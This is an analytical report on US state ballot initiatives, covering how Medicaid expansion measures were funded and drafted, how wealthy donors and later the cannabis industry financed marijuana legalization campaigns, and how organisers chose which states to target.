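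Opponents also persuaded the secretary of state's office in September 2017 to replace "insurance" with "health care coverage" in the ballot question, the Bangor Daily News (2017) reported. The measure still won by almost 18 points.

### Three ways to pay, on one day

A year later four states voted on the same day, and their measures handled funding in three different ways.

Like Maine's measure, those in Idaho and Nebraska named no funding source. Nebraska's share of the cost would be an estimated $50 to $60 million a year, and the University of Nebraska-Lincoln listed the need to find that revenue as a disadvantage of the initiative. The Wall Street Journal's editorial page suggested that both campaigns had left out a funding source so that voters wouldn't notice the cost.

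There is a decent case for leaving a tax out of the initiative. Legislatures set budgets every year and can choose among taxes, savings and cuts as conditions change, whereas a tax fixed in an initiative may raise too little or too much. A tax also gives opponents something other than health care to attack. But without one, the initiative depends for funding on the same legislators who refused to expand Medicaid.

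Utah's Proposition 3 did include a tax. It raised the state sales tax from 4.70% to 4.85%, except on groceries, which WYSU (2018) worked out as about 1.5 cents on every $10 of nonfood purchases. The official analysis in Ballotpedia's *Utah Proposition 3, Medicaid Expansion Initiative (2018)* projected that this would more than cover the state's cost at first:

| Fiscal year | State's share of the cost | Revenue from the tax | Surplus |
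|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $53 million | $84 million | $31 million |
| 2021 | $78 million | $88 million | $10 million |

The surplus shrank by two-thirds in a year because the cost grew much faster than the revenue. Robert Spendlove, a Republican legislator, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that he was "very concerned about our ability to fund this expansion". Part of the cost growth was a one-time effect of the falling federal share, but he had some reason to worry about later years.

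The ballot wording didn't help the supporters, because it made the tax increase sound much bigger. It described the change as an increase of 0.15% in the tax rate, "resulting in a 3.191% increase in the current tax rate". The second figure is the same rise of 0.15 percentage points, expressed as a percentage of the current rate.

The tax doesn't seem to have lost the measure many votes. Utah's yes vote was within a quarter of a percentage point of Nebraska's, where the initiative had no tax. But the two states differ in other ways. Utah's legislature had passed a smaller expansion that spring, so some voters may have thought the problem was already being solved. That plan covered adults only up to the poverty line and needed federal approval, according to the Gardner Policy Institute, a research group at the University of Utah. It would have reached about 70,000 people, instead of 150,000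 under the initiative.

It is clearer that the sales tax created no rich opponent, because everybody in Utah would pay a little and no company had enough at stake to finance a campaign against it. But the legislature still replaced the measure about three months after the vote, even though it named a source of funding.

### Montana's tobacco tax

Montana's legislature had already expanded Medicaid in 2015, but only until June 30, 2019. Hospitals and health groups feared that lawmakers would let the program lapse, so they proposed I-185, an initiative that would have removed the expiry date and raised tobacco taxes to help pay for the program.

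A poll was part of the reason for choosing tobacco. The Montana Hospital Association had results from a December 2016 survey of 500 Montanans on which taxes they would be willing to see raised. Respondents named only two, including tobacco, according to *The tobacco tax poll behind I-185* (2018), a post on the local political blog Flathead Memo. Supporters could also tell voters that nonsmokers wouldn't pay the tax.

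According to Ballotpedia's *Montana I-185, Extend Medicaid Expansion and Increase Tobacco Taxes Initiative (2018)*, the measure would have raised the cigarette tax by $2.00, to $3.70 a pack. It would have taxed moist snuff at 83% of the wholesale price or $3.70 per 1.2 ounces, whichever was higher. It would also have raised the tax on all other tobacco products by 33% of the wholesale price and created a new tax on e-cigarettes of 33% of the wholesale price.

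Unlike a sales tax, these tobacco tax increases would have fallen on the customers of a few companies, and higher prices reduce smoking. Medicaid also covers help with quitting. In KFF Health News' *Tobacco Tax Battle Could Torch Montana Medicaid Expansion* (2018), Ben Miller of the Well Being Trust, a health nonprofit, called the combination a "double whammy" for tobacco companies. Altria, the maker of Marlboro, supplied 98.5% of the opposition's money. It hadn't spent as much on any other state proposition since at least 2004, although Montana had fewer than 200,000 smokers. The spending made commercial sense because Altria's contribution was less than a quarter of the estimated $74.3 million a year that the new taxes would have raised by 2023.

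The supporters had expected the companies to fight back. "We poked the bear, that's for sure," said their spokeswoman, Amanda Cahill. They raised almost $10 million, most of it from the hospitals, but opponents still outspent them. Nebraska's campaign had less than a third as much.

The tobacco tax also drew objections from vape shop owners, who opposed a new tax on products that they argued help people stop smoking. In *Montana Initiative 185 Mixes Medicaid Funding with Unstable Tax Revenue*, Drenkard criticised paying for a lasting program this way, and the ballot title stated that revenue might decline as fewer people used tobacco. I-185 earmarked less than half of the projected revenue: up to $26 million a year for expanded Medicaid and up to $10 million for smoking prevention, veterans' services and home care, and one opponent called the rest a blank check for politicians.

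The ballot title mentioned Medicaid only after four sentences about tobacco taxes. In a poll of 2,000 people in September and early October, 40.8% supported the measure and 41.4% opposed it. It lost by 27,097 votes. If the poll was accurate, undecided voters voted against it by almost two to one.

None of this shows that Montanans opposed Medicaid expansion. Conner (2019), in *Would Montanans have approved a single-subject initiative repealing the sunset*, pointed out that they never voted on the expiry date alone, so nobody knows what they would have decided. The next spring, the legislature extended the program until 2025 and added work requirements.

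It's also hard to separate the effect of the tax from the effect of the money spent against it. A $2 tax might have lost even without Altria's advertising, and the hospitals' early poll couldn't show how support would hold up against $17 million. But the tax prompted that spending, since a tax on one industry can poll well and still give the industry a reason to spend heavily against it. None of the three later campaigns included a tax.

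### Clauses against extra conditions

A legislature that can't block expansion can still shrink it, for example by requiring enrollees to work or by capping their number. Utah's alternative plan did both. The drafters of the 2018 measures therefore tried to rule out such conditions in advance, using different methods.

Idaho's text was the simplest. It kept Maine's 90-day deadline for filing a plan and required the state to expand eligibility "notwithstanding any provision of law or federal waiver to the contrary". It didn't mention work requirements or other conditions on enrollees.

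Nebraska's measure went further. It tied eligibility to the federal rules in effect on January 1, 2018, presumably because Congress had spent much of 2017 trying to repeal the Affordable Care Act. It also required the health department to take "all actions necessary to maximize federal financial participation" and barred "greater or additional burdens or restrictions on eligibility, enrollment, benefits, or access", according to the text published by the Nebraska Secretary of State.

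Utah's Proposition 3 instead barred the state from cutting its existing program. The state could not make its eligibility rules stricter than they had been on January 1, 2017, add enrollment limits, reduce benefits or raise copayments. It also had to keep paying doctors and hospitals at least the 2017 rates, adjusted for inflation. These rules applied to all of Medicaid and to the children's health insurance program, so they protected many more people than the expansion itself would cover. They also limited the legislature's control over a large part of the budget.

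All of these measures were statutes, which was a serious weakness. Utah's legislature can change an initiated statute by a simple majority at any time, including any clause against new conditions. Utah and Idaho both passed work requirements within about five months of the vote.

The next three campaigns proposed constitutional amendments. In Missouri, organizers had first drafted an initiated statute for 2018 but abandoned it without submitting signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Medicaid Expansion Initiative (2018)*. Their 2020 measure was an amendment that reused two of Nebraska's provisions in nearly the same words. It required state agencies to maximize federal funding, and it prohibited "greater or additional burdens" on people in the expansion than on "any other population eligible for Medicaid".

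Because of the comparison with other enrollees, Missouri could impose a new condition on the expansion group only if it imposed the same one on everybody in Medicaid, including people who are pregnant, elderly or disabled. Few politicians would want to do that. Oklahoma's and South Dakota's amendments contained similar prohibitions, and the Fairness Project described Oklahoma's as putting expansion "out of reach from political meddling".

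The amendments still didn't name a source of money, which nearly kept Missouri's off the ballot. Two conservative groups sued, arguing that the state constitution requires an initiative that appropriates money to say where the money will come from. The courts ruled that the amendment appropriated nothing, because it changed who was eligible and left the budget to the legislature. Missouri's drafters had thus avoided both a tax and a legal defect, but legislators could still refuse to fund the expansion, as they did in 2021.

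The official cost estimate for Missouri's 2020 amendment ranged from an annual cost of at least $200 million by 2026 to annual savings of $1 billion, so both sides could use it.

South Dakota's 2022 amendment kept the same basic design. By then supporters could cite results from other states, and Kelly Hall of the Fairness Project told Axios that skepticism had diminished a lot since 2018. Greg Jamison, a Republican legislator, made an advertisement supporting the measure on economic grounds.

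### The remaining states and Florida

Ten states have not expanded Medicaid: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Kansas, Mississippi, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Wisconsin and Wyoming. Only Florida and Wyoming have a working initiative process that could be used to expand it. Mississippi's process has been unusable since 2021, and the other seven states can expand Medicaid only through the legislature.

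Wyoming is an unattractive target. It allows only initiated statutes, which legislators changed after passage in Utah and Idaho, and it counts voters who skip the question as voting no.

Florida would matter far more, because expansion there could cover up to 3.7 million people, according to the campaign, Florida Decides Healthcare. That is more than the 2.5 million Floridians who had no insurance in 2024, so it must include many who already have other coverage. The campaign's director, Mitch Emerson, told WUSF's *Medicaid Expansion* that the state could pay its share from existing revenue, so Florida's plan doesn't depend on a new tax, unlike the measures in Utah and Montana.

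The campaign began collecting signatures in 2024 for a vote in 2026. In 2025 the legislature passed HB 1205, which requires people who collect more than 25 signatures to register with the state and take training. Collectors must also be US citizens and Florida residents. The law cut the time campaigns have to hand in signed petitions from 30 days to ten and raised the fines for mistakes. Governor Ron DeSantis said it would prevent fraud. Emerson said it changed the rules "in the middle of the game" and that expansion would certainly have been on the 2026 ballot without it. He has an interest in blaming the law, and the campaign would still have needed about 880,000 valid signatures.

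Florida Decides Healthcare challenged the law in federal court and moved its target to 2028. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network and the American Heart Association then joined the effort, according to WLRN's *Coalition working on Medicaid expansion in Florida grows by two* (2026). The amendment would also need 60% of the vote, a share that only Idaho's measure reached among the seven expansion measures that have passed.

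The campaign now asks supporters to request a petition online, then mails it to them to fill in, instead of sending canvassers to busy streets. By the end of summer 2026, it had received around 20,000 requests.

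## Who paid for marijuana legalization, and in what sequence did the campaigns proceed?

The Fairness Project began with one union's money, whereas the marijuana campaigns began with money from three rich men: hedge fund investor George Soros, longtime Progressive Insurance head Peter Lewis, and John Sperling, who founded the for-profit University of Phoenix. From 1996 they paid for most of the medical marijuana measures. In the 2000s more of their money went through national advocacy groups, which campaigned to legalize adult use and first succeeded in 2012. Marijuana companies later took over much of the funding. In 2024 a single company supplied 94% of the money for an unsuccessful Florida campaign.

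### Three donors and Proposition 215

In the 1970s the movement was mostly one small group, the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML). Liberal foundations wouldn't fund it, so it relied heavily on $100,000 a year from the Playboy Foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can Big Donors Ever Move the Needle on Controversial Causes?* (2024). Oregon replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts with a fine in 1973, and ten states passed similar laws within five years, but then the movement stalled.

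Soros thought marijuana was fairly harmless and that treating drug use as a crime was a mistake. In 1994 he and Ethan Nadelmann, a Princeton professor who had been making the same argument, set up a drug policy institute called the Lindesmith Center.

Two years later, California activists were collecting signatures for Proposition 215, a ballot initiative to protect patients who used marijuana on a doctor's recommendation. Dennis Peron, who ran a cannabis buyers' club in San Francisco, led the effort, but his volunteers were struggling to reach the 433,000 signatures they needed. Nadelmann persuaded Soros, Lewis and Sperling to pledge $500,000 each, and professional consultants took over the campaign.

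Supporters eventually raised $2.48 million, 64% of it from the three men and groups linked to them, while opponents raised $33,612. These figures come from *Tracking the Money That's Legalizing Marijuana And Why It Matters* (2017), a report by National Families in Action, which opposes legalization. The measure passed with 55% of the vote.

The consultants also changed who spoke for the measure. AIDS patients had driven much of the demand for medical marijuana, but the campaign kept them in the background. Its commercials featured a school principal who had survived breast cancer, a cancer doctor, and a nurse who had given marijuana to her sick husband. National Families in Action complains that the advertisements never told voters about a clause covering "any other illness for which marijuana provides relief". That criticism of the advertising is fair, although anybody could read the clause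 in the measure's text.

Arizona voted on the same day, and the three men gave nearly all of the $1.63 million that supporters raised there. Proposition 200 allowed doctors to prescribe any drug in Schedule I, the federal category for drugs with no accepted medical use, which includes heroin and LSD. One of the commercials instead emphasised that violent drug offenders would serve their full sentences. Voters approved the measure, but the legislature soon overturned it. Later initiatives elsewhere copied California's wording, under which doctors recommend marijuana rather than prescribe it.

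After these wins, Nadelmann persuaded each of the three donors to commit $10 million to changing drug policy, mostly for medical marijuana. By the end of 2000, voters in Alaska, Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Oregon and Washington had approved medical marijuana measures with 54% to 65% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *History of marijuana ballot measures and laws*.

National Families in Action attributes 89% of the money that supporters raised between 1996 and 2009 to the three men. That figure is too high because it counts everything given by two advocacy groups that Soros and Lewis supported. Nadelmann told The Washington Times (2014) that one of these groups, the Drug Policy Alliance, got only about a third of its general budget from Soros and had around 25,000 small donors. Still, it's hard to see who else would have paid for these campaigns.

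### The national groups and their jobs

Former NORML staff founded the Marijuana Policy Project (MPP) in 1995. Lewis became its main backer and chaired its board, partly because he wanted to focus on marijuana and weaken Nadelmann's control of the movement. MPP specialised in writing initiatives and running campaigns. For Alaska's adult-use measure in 2014, it drafted the text, paid the signature gatherers and supplied $836,333, about three-quarters of what supporters raised.

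The Drug Policy Alliance (DPA) grew out of Soros's Lindesmith Center in 2000, with Nadelmann as its head. It worked on drug laws in general and raised money from wealthy donors. It paid for research, such as a study projecting that legalization could bring Colorado up to $100 million in revenue. Its political arm tended to give to campaigns in their last months, when they were buying advertising. When the Clinton administration threatened California doctors who recommended marijuana, the DPA and the American Civil Liberties Union sued on the doctors' behalf and won.

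After Lewis died in 2013, his former adviser Graham Boyd became director of New Approach PAC, a 527 organisation founded in 2014 that pooled money from several donors. It gave $4.35 million to the Massachusetts adult-use campaign in 2016 and $1.78 million to Michigan's in 2018, according to Ballotpedia's *New Approach PAC*. These contributions made up about 64% of the supporters' money in Massachusetts and 48% in Michigan.

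MPP mostly supplied campaign staff and legal texts, while DPA and New Approach mostly supplied money. A committee in each state then ran the campaign under a local name. Colorado's committee was called the Campaign to Regulate Marijuana Like Alcohol, and MPP reused the name elsewhere.

Local activists did not always want this help. In Maine, a group called Legalize Maine proposed its own initiative in 2015, which would have put the agriculture department in charge of the new market, while MPP's version put the state's alcohol regulator in charge. Negotiations failed after three months, and Legalize Maine's president told News21, a student reporting project, that MPP saw the state as "another notch in their belt". The two sides must have settled later, since a group of small marijuana farmers was helping to lead the single initiative that reached the ballot in 2016.

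About 20 local groups in California drafted adult-use initiatives for 2016. Sean Parker, the founder of Napster and a former president of Facebook, joined Nadelmann in backing a competing initiative, and the other groups suspended their efforts once they saw how much Parker might spend. Dale Gieringer of NORML's California chapter called it "a hostile buyout by a billionaire". The initiative became Proposition 64 and won with 57% of the vote. Having one well-funded measure on the ballot surely helped.

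### Early losses and Proposition 19

Voters rejected the first adult-use measures, in Nevada in 2002 and 2006, in Alaska in 2004 and in Colorado in 2006. Supporters raised about $5.5 million for these four votes. In Nevada in 2006, they lost despite having almost 14 times as much money as their opponents. Mason Tvert, who later co-directed the winning campaign in Colorado, said voters had accepted medical marijuana but still feared "marijuana for fun".

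The major donors didn't want to attempt a legalization measure in California in 2010 because they expected to do better in a presidential election year, when more young people vote. Richard Lee, who ran a medical marijuana business in Oakland, went ahead and put $1.5 million, most of his savings, into Proposition 19. Soros added $1 million shortly before the vote. The measure lost with 53.5% voting no, according to the University of Colorado (2012).

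The donors might have been right about the timing, since California approved Proposition 64 in a presidential year. Proposition 19 needed a four-point swing to pass, which a presidential electorate could conceivably have provided. But support for legalization was also rising nationally, and Alaska and Oregon approved adult use in the 2014 midterms.

### Colorado and Washington, 2012

The draft of Washington's initiative let people grow marijuana at home. Polls showed that this was unpopular, and the donors would not fund the initiative until the provision was removed. Home growing for adult use is still illegal there.

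Supporters in Washington State raised $6.2 million, and opponents raised $15,995. Soros and Lewis together gave $3.54 million of the supporters' money, or 57%, according to The New Republic's *In Washington, Marijuana Proponents Outspent Opponents 400 to 1*. The Washington Times also counted donations from their nonprofits and put the share at 68%. For Colorado, it attributed 67% of the main campaign's money to nonprofits associated with the two men. The common claim that they paid for two-thirds of the 2012 campaigns comes from these figures.

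The Colorado share depends on how one counts MPP's money. MPP and Lewis gave almost $2.1 million, or about 87%, of the $2.4 million reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Unlikely allies behind marijuana votes in Washington, Colorado* (2012). Tvert said MPP collected no money from Soros or Lewis for the initiative. This could be true of gifts made specifically for Colorado, but Lewis had funded MPP for years. He had also paid nearly all of the $779,000 that a separate group spent on research and television advertising around Colorado Springs a year before the vote.

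In Washington, the Riverstyx Foundation also gave $500,000 to the legalization campaign, and the soap company Dr. Bronner's gave $75,000. Most of the opposition's small budget there came from medical marijuana dispensaries, which disliked a provision on driving with marijuana in the bloodstream. Colorado's opponents had one large backer, a group founded by the businessman Mel Sembler, which gave $254,865.

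MPP's spokesman told The New Republic that opponents needed donations less because the support of police associations gave them authority. Kevin Sabet, a former White House drug policy adviser who opposes legalization, replied that government can't campaign against initiatives, and that treatment groups had kept quiet for fear of being accused of campaigning with public money. He said his side had no donors like Soros or Lewis. Sabet's argument is stronger, because a campaign with police endorsements still needs money for television ads.

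Oregon also voted on legalization in 2012, with Measure 80. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) reported that the measure polled poorly and that Soros and Lewis did not fund it. Supporters raised about $570,000 and lost. Two years later, a new Oregon measure passed with $9.2 million in backing, including $1.85 million from New Approach.

### Every adult-use vote, 2010–2024

The table lists statewide votes and the Washington, D.C., vote. The money figures come from Ballotpedia, except the 2012 Oregon figures, which come from National Families in Action.

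| Year | Place | Yes vote | Result | Supporters raised | Opponents raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | California | 46.5% | Lost | $4.3 million | $340,000 |
| 2012 | Colorado | 55.3% | Won | $3.3 million | $707,000 |
| 2012 | Oregon | Under 50% | Lost | $570,000 | $71,000 |
| 2012 | Washington | 55.7% | Won | $6.2 million | $16,000 |
| 2014 | Alaska | 53.2% | Won | $1.0 million | $173,000 |
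| 2014 | Oregon | 56.1% | Won | $9.2 million | $180,000 |
| 2014 | Washington, D.C. | 70.1% | Won | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2015 | Ohio | 36% | Lost | $20.1 million | $2.2 million |
| 2016 | Arizona | Under 50% | Lost | $6.5 million | $6.4 million |
| 2016 | California | 57.1% | Won | $25.1 million | $2.1 million |
| 2016 | Maine | 50.3% | Won | $3.4 million | $294,000 |
| 2016 | Massachusetts | 53.7% | Won | $6.8 million | $3.1 million |
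| 2016 | Nevada | 54.5% | Won | $4.3 million | $3.8 million |
| 2018 | Michigan | 55.9% | Won | $3.7 million | $2.7 million |
| 2018 | North Dakota | Under 50% | Lost | $89,000 | $344,000 |
| 2020 | Arizona | 60.0% | Won | $6.0 million | $1.1 million |
| 2020 | Montana | 56.9% | Won | $7.5 million | $323,000 |
| 2020 | New Jersey (referred) | 67.1% | Won | $1.1 million | $9,000 |
| 2020 | South Dakota | Over 50% | Won, then overturned in court | $2.4 million | $259,000 |
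| 2022 | Arkansas | 43.8% | Lost | $14.1 million | $2.3 million |
| 2022 | Maryland (referred) | 67.2% | Won | $429,000 | $6,000 |
| 2022 | Missouri | 53.1% | Won | $8.8 million | Nothing |
| 2022 | North Dakota | 45.1% | Lost | $616,000 | $4,000 |
| 2022 | South Dakota | 47.1% | Lost | $181,000 | $513,000 |
| 2023 | Ohio | 57.2% | Won | $6.7 million | $928,000 |
| 2023 | Oklahoma | 38.3% | Lost | $5.0 million | $279,000 |
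| 2024 | Florida | 55.9% | Lost (60% needed) | $153.8 million | $33.6 million |
| 2024 | North Dakota | 47.5% | Lost | $520,000 | Nothing |
| 2024 | South Dakota | 44.5% | Lost | $1.6 million | $506,000 |

Supporters won 14 of the 19 votes through 2020 but only three of the ten since then, including one in Maryland that the legislature had put on the ballot. They raised more than their opponents in all but two of the votes with fundraising figures, but lost ten of the votes in which they had raised more. By 2026 opponents were using initiatives too, with one on the November ballot in Massachusetts to end legal sales, according to the Moritz College of Law's *Drugs on the Ballot*.

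### Was medical marijuana a planned first step?

Opponents have long said that the medical campaigns were a trick to prepare voters for full legalization. Nadelmann and his allies denied it at the time.

Some people on their side had said otherwise. In 1993 NORML's director, Richard Cowan, told a conference that medical access was the key to full legalization and called it "our strongest suit". Zimmerman, the consultant who ran the Proposition 215 campaign, said polling had convinced him that medical marijuana could win and could serve as "an opening argument" for legalizing recreational use. In 2000 he told a NORML conference that campaigns should use polls and focus groups to find out how far voters would go, and write initiatives accordingly.

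But Cowan and Zimmerman weren't the donors. National Families in Action reports that in 1992 Soros offered activists money if they stopped demanding outright legalization and worked on "winnable issues like medical marijuana". He may have wanted legalization in stages, or only the modest reforms. He was slow to endorse legalization later, which fits the second reading better. Sperling wanted drug users to get treatment instead of punishment. The Arizona measure he led covered heroin as well as marijuana, so it seems unlikely that he meant it to make voters comfortable with recreational marijuana. Lewis, who used marijuana for pain after a partial leg amputation, was the most interested in legalizing it.

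The spending gives the opponents more support. National Families in Action points out that the donors largely dropped medical measures once they began winning on adult use. In its data for 2014 to 2016, the three donors and their groups gave about $42 million to adult-use campaigns and under $2 million to medical ones. The data don't support its conclusion that the donors never believed marijuana was medicine, because many states already had medical laws by then and adult-use laws also give patients access. The donors were also hardly hiding their aims by then, because they had paid openly for adult-use campaigns since the early 2000s.

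The charge seems true of the strategists, probably true of Lewis, and doubtful for Soros and Sperling. Nadelmann presumably knew what his consultant thought, and if so, the public denials in the 1990s were misleading.

Medical laws usually came first, whether or not anyone planned it that way. Of the 13 states that have legalized adult use by initiative, all but Ohio had approved medical marijuana by popular vote four to 20 years earlier. But approving medical marijuana didn't always lead to legalizing adult use. Adult-use measures failed in Arkansas, Florida, North Dakota, Oklahoma and South Dakota after voters there had approved medical marijuana. In South Dakota, 70% of voters supported medical marijuana in 2020, and 44% supported adult use four years later.

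### Outside money and local support

Critics also objected that the campaigns weren't popular movements. John Walters, who directed drug policy under President George W. Bush, said legalization "hasn't come from a groundswell of the people". Alaska's 2014 adult-use campaign supports his view, since residents gave it only about $22,000, while opponents raised $189,096.

Yet 53% of Alaska's voters approved the measure. Donations show how much a few people care about an issue and can afford to give, not how many people agree with them. Tvert made roughly this argument when he said that countless people want legal marijuana but few can afford to make it possible. In Pew Research Center polls, national support for legalization rose from about 30% in 2000 to more than 50% by 2013.

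A better criticism, made by the Chronicle of Philanthropy, is that few of the donors paid much attention to what would happen after legalization. The Chronicle also credits them with acting fast, spending heavily and sticking with the cause for decades. Groups that try to direct jobs and revenue to people harmed by the old laws have since struggled to find funding. By 2024 most of the original donors had died or moved on.

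New Approach's fundraising also fell, from $10.7 million in 2020 to $2.8 million in 2022 and $60,000 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *New Approach PAC*. Its interests had also changed. In 2022 it put $4.6 million into a psychedelics measure in Colorado, by Ballotpedia's count, and an associated fund gave about $375,000 to the two Dakota marijuana campaigns. The Colorado figure is more than the PAC reported spending that year, so some of it probably came from the associated fund too.

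### The industry becomes a funder

Medical marijuana laws created businesses that stood to gain from legal adult use. In 2010, people and companies in the trade already provided about half the money for California's Proposition 19, by National Families in Action's count. But the industry gave little to Colorado's 2012 campaign. The Center for Public Integrity found that only two of the campaign's 17 major donors had ties to marijuana businesses, and they gave $42,000 out of $3.3 million.

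In 2016 the center examined all donors who had given at least $5,000 to that year's five adult-use campaigns and found that two-thirds had a direct financial stake in marijuana. Philanthropists and advocacy groups still gave most of the money, roughly $7 million of the $11.6 million raised by the time of the analysis. Nevada's campaign relied most on the industry, which accounted for 39 of its 47 major donors and more than half its money. In Massachusetts, 11 of the 18 major donors were from the industry, but they gave only about a sixth of the money.

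Philanthropists also gave most of the money for California's Proposition 64, the most expensive campaign that year. Parker gave $8.5 million and Soros at least $6 million of about $23 million. Weedmaps, a website for finding marijuana shops, gave $1 million. *The Quiet Money Race Behind California's Pot-Legalization Measure* (Huddleston, 2016) reports that Julie Schauer, a retiree in Pennsylvania, gave nearly $1.4 million to the opposition. Some growers also opposed the measure because they feared heavier regulation and competition from big companies.

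From 2010 to 2016, National Families in Action attributes 38% of supporters' money to the industry, compared with 4% before. This overstates the change, because its industry category includes any billionaire who gave over $5 million in one state, which would cover Parker. Without Ohio's 2015 campaign, the share drops to 25%. Growers, processors and dispensary owners largely funded Ohio's next campaign, in 2023.

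Business money was reaching the other side too. Fortune (2016) found trucking, pharmaceutical and gambling companies among the opponents' donors.

### Ohio's monopoly proposal and other drafting favors

A company that pays for an initiative can ask for a text that helps its business. The clearest case is Ohio's Issue 3 in 2015, which would have given the investors who financed the campaign the exclusive right to grow marijuana for profit in the state. They had provided almost all of the campaign's funding of at least $20 million. Investors have an incentive to seek such terms because an ordinary legalization measure would also benefit their future competitors.

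But the clause also gave supporters of legalization a reason to vote no. Some longtime activists were relieved when 64% of voters (according to Cannabis Business Times) rejected the measure. MPP's director, Rob Kampia, had already called the attempt premature. Nadelmann said afterwards, "We don't want to be creating mini-Ohios here", and predicted that the movement would lose influence over the laws as donors with social motives gave less.

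Ohio approved a different adult-use measure in 2023 with 57% of the vote. It allowed adults to grow six plants each, up to 12 per household, and its campaign cost a third as much as the one in 2015. The industry largely paid for both campaigns, so voters weren't objecting to industry money in itself. The monopoly clause probably explains much of the 2015 defeat, but national opinion had also moved toward legalization by 2023.

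Other measures gave donors smaller advantages. Nevada's gave existing medical dispensaries the first chance at adult-use retail licences and beer distributors the first chance to distribute marijuana, and both groups donated to the campaign. California's Proposition 64 required laboratory testing, and a testing laboratory was among its minor donors. The laboratory's owner admitted that he would benefit, but said he and his clients mainly wanted the state to recognise them as legitimate businesses. Testing also protects customers, so the donor's interest doesn't make the requirement a bad one.

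Although home growers compete with shops, limits on home growing are weaker evidence of industry influence than one might expect. Of the 13 states that legalized adult use by initiative, 12 allowed some home growing. The exception is Washington, where philanthropists removed home growing from the initiative after seeing polls.

Dan Riffle, an MPP lobbyist, resigned because he thought the group had become too close to the industry. He argued that drug policy should reduce demand, while companies profit from raising it. Steve White, who ran a multistate dispensary company, had put over $54,000 into Arizona's campaign. He told the Center for Public Integrity that he did so partly to protect medical users from unfair prosecution. MPP wanted more money from the industry, and Tvert complained in 2016 that most marijuana businesses contributed nothing.

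### Florida, 2024

Florida's Amendment 3 shows how far funding had shifted to the marijuana industry. Supporters raised $153.8 million, slightly more than all the other campaigns in the table combined. Trulieve, the state's largest medical marijuana operator, gave $144.6 million of it, Ballotpedia reported.

Trulieve paid for the petition almost alone. Several competitors contributed only in late March 2024, days before the Florida Supreme Court allowed the measure onto the ballot. Verano gave $2.2 million and Curaleaf $2 million, according to Orlando Weekly. The competitors would also have gained from the amendment, so it made sense for them to let Trulieve take the early risk.

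Florida's 2024 amendment favored companies already in the market. The wording in Ballotpedia's *Florida Amendment 3, Marijuana Legalization Initiative (2024)* let existing medical marijuana operators sell to all adults from the day the amendment took effect, six months after the vote. The legislature could license other sellers but did not have to. The amendment gave adults the right to possess, buy and use marijuana but not to grow it.

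Caplin News' *Pot giant Trulieve, funding legalization with Amendment 3, pushes back* reported that opponents accused Trulieve of trying to create a monopoly, which the company disputed. "Monopoly" is too strong, because all of the state's medical operators would have had the same right and legislators could have admitted more. Ohio's proposal, by contrast, reserved commercial growing for the campaign's investors. But Trulieve would have started with the largest medical business in the state, and new competitors would have needed help from a legislature that opposed legalization.

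Opponents of Amendment 3 also had more money than usual, $33.6 million. The financier Ken Griffin pledged $12 million (Marques and Smith, 2024, *Ken Griffin pledges $12 million to defeat recreational pot legalization in Florida*). Governor DeSantis set up a committee to fight both Amendment 3 and the abortion amendment, and warned that Florida's cities would smell of marijuana. Donald Trump supported Amendment 3.

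The amendment won 55.9% of the vote, about 436,000 votes short of the required 60%. Arizona's in 2020 is the only state initiative to legalize adult use that has reached 60%. The opposition group Smart Approaches to Marijuana (SAM, 2024) presented Florida's result as a victory for public health over an industry that had outspent its opponents by nearly five to one. Opponents did win under Florida's rules, but the yes share was slightly higher than the one that legalized marijuana in Colorado in 2012.

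After the defeat, the campaign said it was open to letting people grow marijuana at home, according to WLRN (2024). It soon began work on a revised proposal for 2026, and Trulieve again paid almost the whole cost. The committee spent about $19.5 million in the first three months of 2025, when donors other than Trulieve gave a total of $1,420, WUSF (2025) reported.

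## How did the programs decide where and when to go to the ballot?

The Fairness Project and the national marijuana groups tended to be choosier than Trulieve about when to go to the ballot. Kelly Hall told Daily Kos, a progressive news site, in 2023 that a ballot campaign, unlike a candidate race, starts with deciding whether to hold a vote at all. Local groups often begin discussing that question, along with the measure's wording and timing, two years before the vote.

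In interviews, the organisers repeatedly named the same conditions, though nobody seems to have used a formula. A state needs a legal route to the ballot and a legislature that won't act. The measure needs a credible local sponsor, a petition the campaign can afford, a suitable election date and enough support to survive an opposing campaign. Mason Tvert told News21 that the Marijuana Policy Project (MPP) looked at a state's history of marijuana reform, the makeup of its legislature, the governor's position and the strength of local advocacy groups. His colleague Karen O'Keefe added money and viability in an interview with Business View Magazine (2019). The organisers gave these accounts afterwards, so the real decisions were probably messier.

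Hall also considers some subjects unsuitable for a ballot measure in any state. In *Ballot initiatives in 2022 and beyond*, an interview on the podcast When the People Decide, she said the Affordable Care Act could never have passed as a ballot measure because it had too many interlocking parts. Medicaid expansion is one part of that act, and voters can answer yes or no to it.

### How bad is a loss?

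Jonathan Schleifer, Hall's predecessor, said the Fairness Project's first rule was winning and its second was not losing. In Blue Tent's *Jonathan Schleifer on Winning on Healthcare and Wages with Ballots Initiatives*, he argued that a defeat gives opponents a talking point that can set back lobbying in the legislature by years or even decades. "We only advance campaigns that we know we can win," he said. But the project backed Montana's Medicaid measure, which lost, so this can't be literally true.

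The marijuana campaigns give some reason to doubt that defeats do so much damage. Of the 13 states that legalized adult use by initiative, seven had voted against it at least once before. Montana's legislature also renewed Medicaid expansion the spring after voters rejected the initiative. Defeats may still have delayed some of the later wins.

### A legal route and an unwilling legislature

After the 2020 election, Schleifer counted four states that had an initiative process but hadn't expanded Medicaid: Florida, Mississippi, South Dakota and Wyoming. The project was already working with coalitions in Mississippi and South Dakota. The South Dakota campaign won in 2022. In Mississippi, the 2021 court ruling on signatures shut down the initiative process before the measure could reach voters.

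Texas had more uninsured people than any other state but no statewide initiative process. The Fairness Project instead worked on paid leave in Dallas and San Antonio, where the city councils adopted it under pressure. The group couldn't do the same with Medicaid because cities have no power to expand it.

Advocates normally try the legislature first, even where an initiative is possible, because it is what Hall described as the "less arduous, less expensive path". In Maine, legislators had passed Medicaid expansion but couldn't get it past the governor. Organizers decided before the November 2016 election that they would need a ballot measure even if Hillary Clinton became president.

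California's $15 wage initiative shows when to withdraw. According to the Fairness Project, its sponsors dropped it after the legislature passed the increase, and legislative leaders said publicly that they had acted because the initiative had qualified for the ballot. Schleifer said the same legislature had failed to pass a smaller increase months earlier. A petition can therefore be worth funding even if the measure never goes to a vote.

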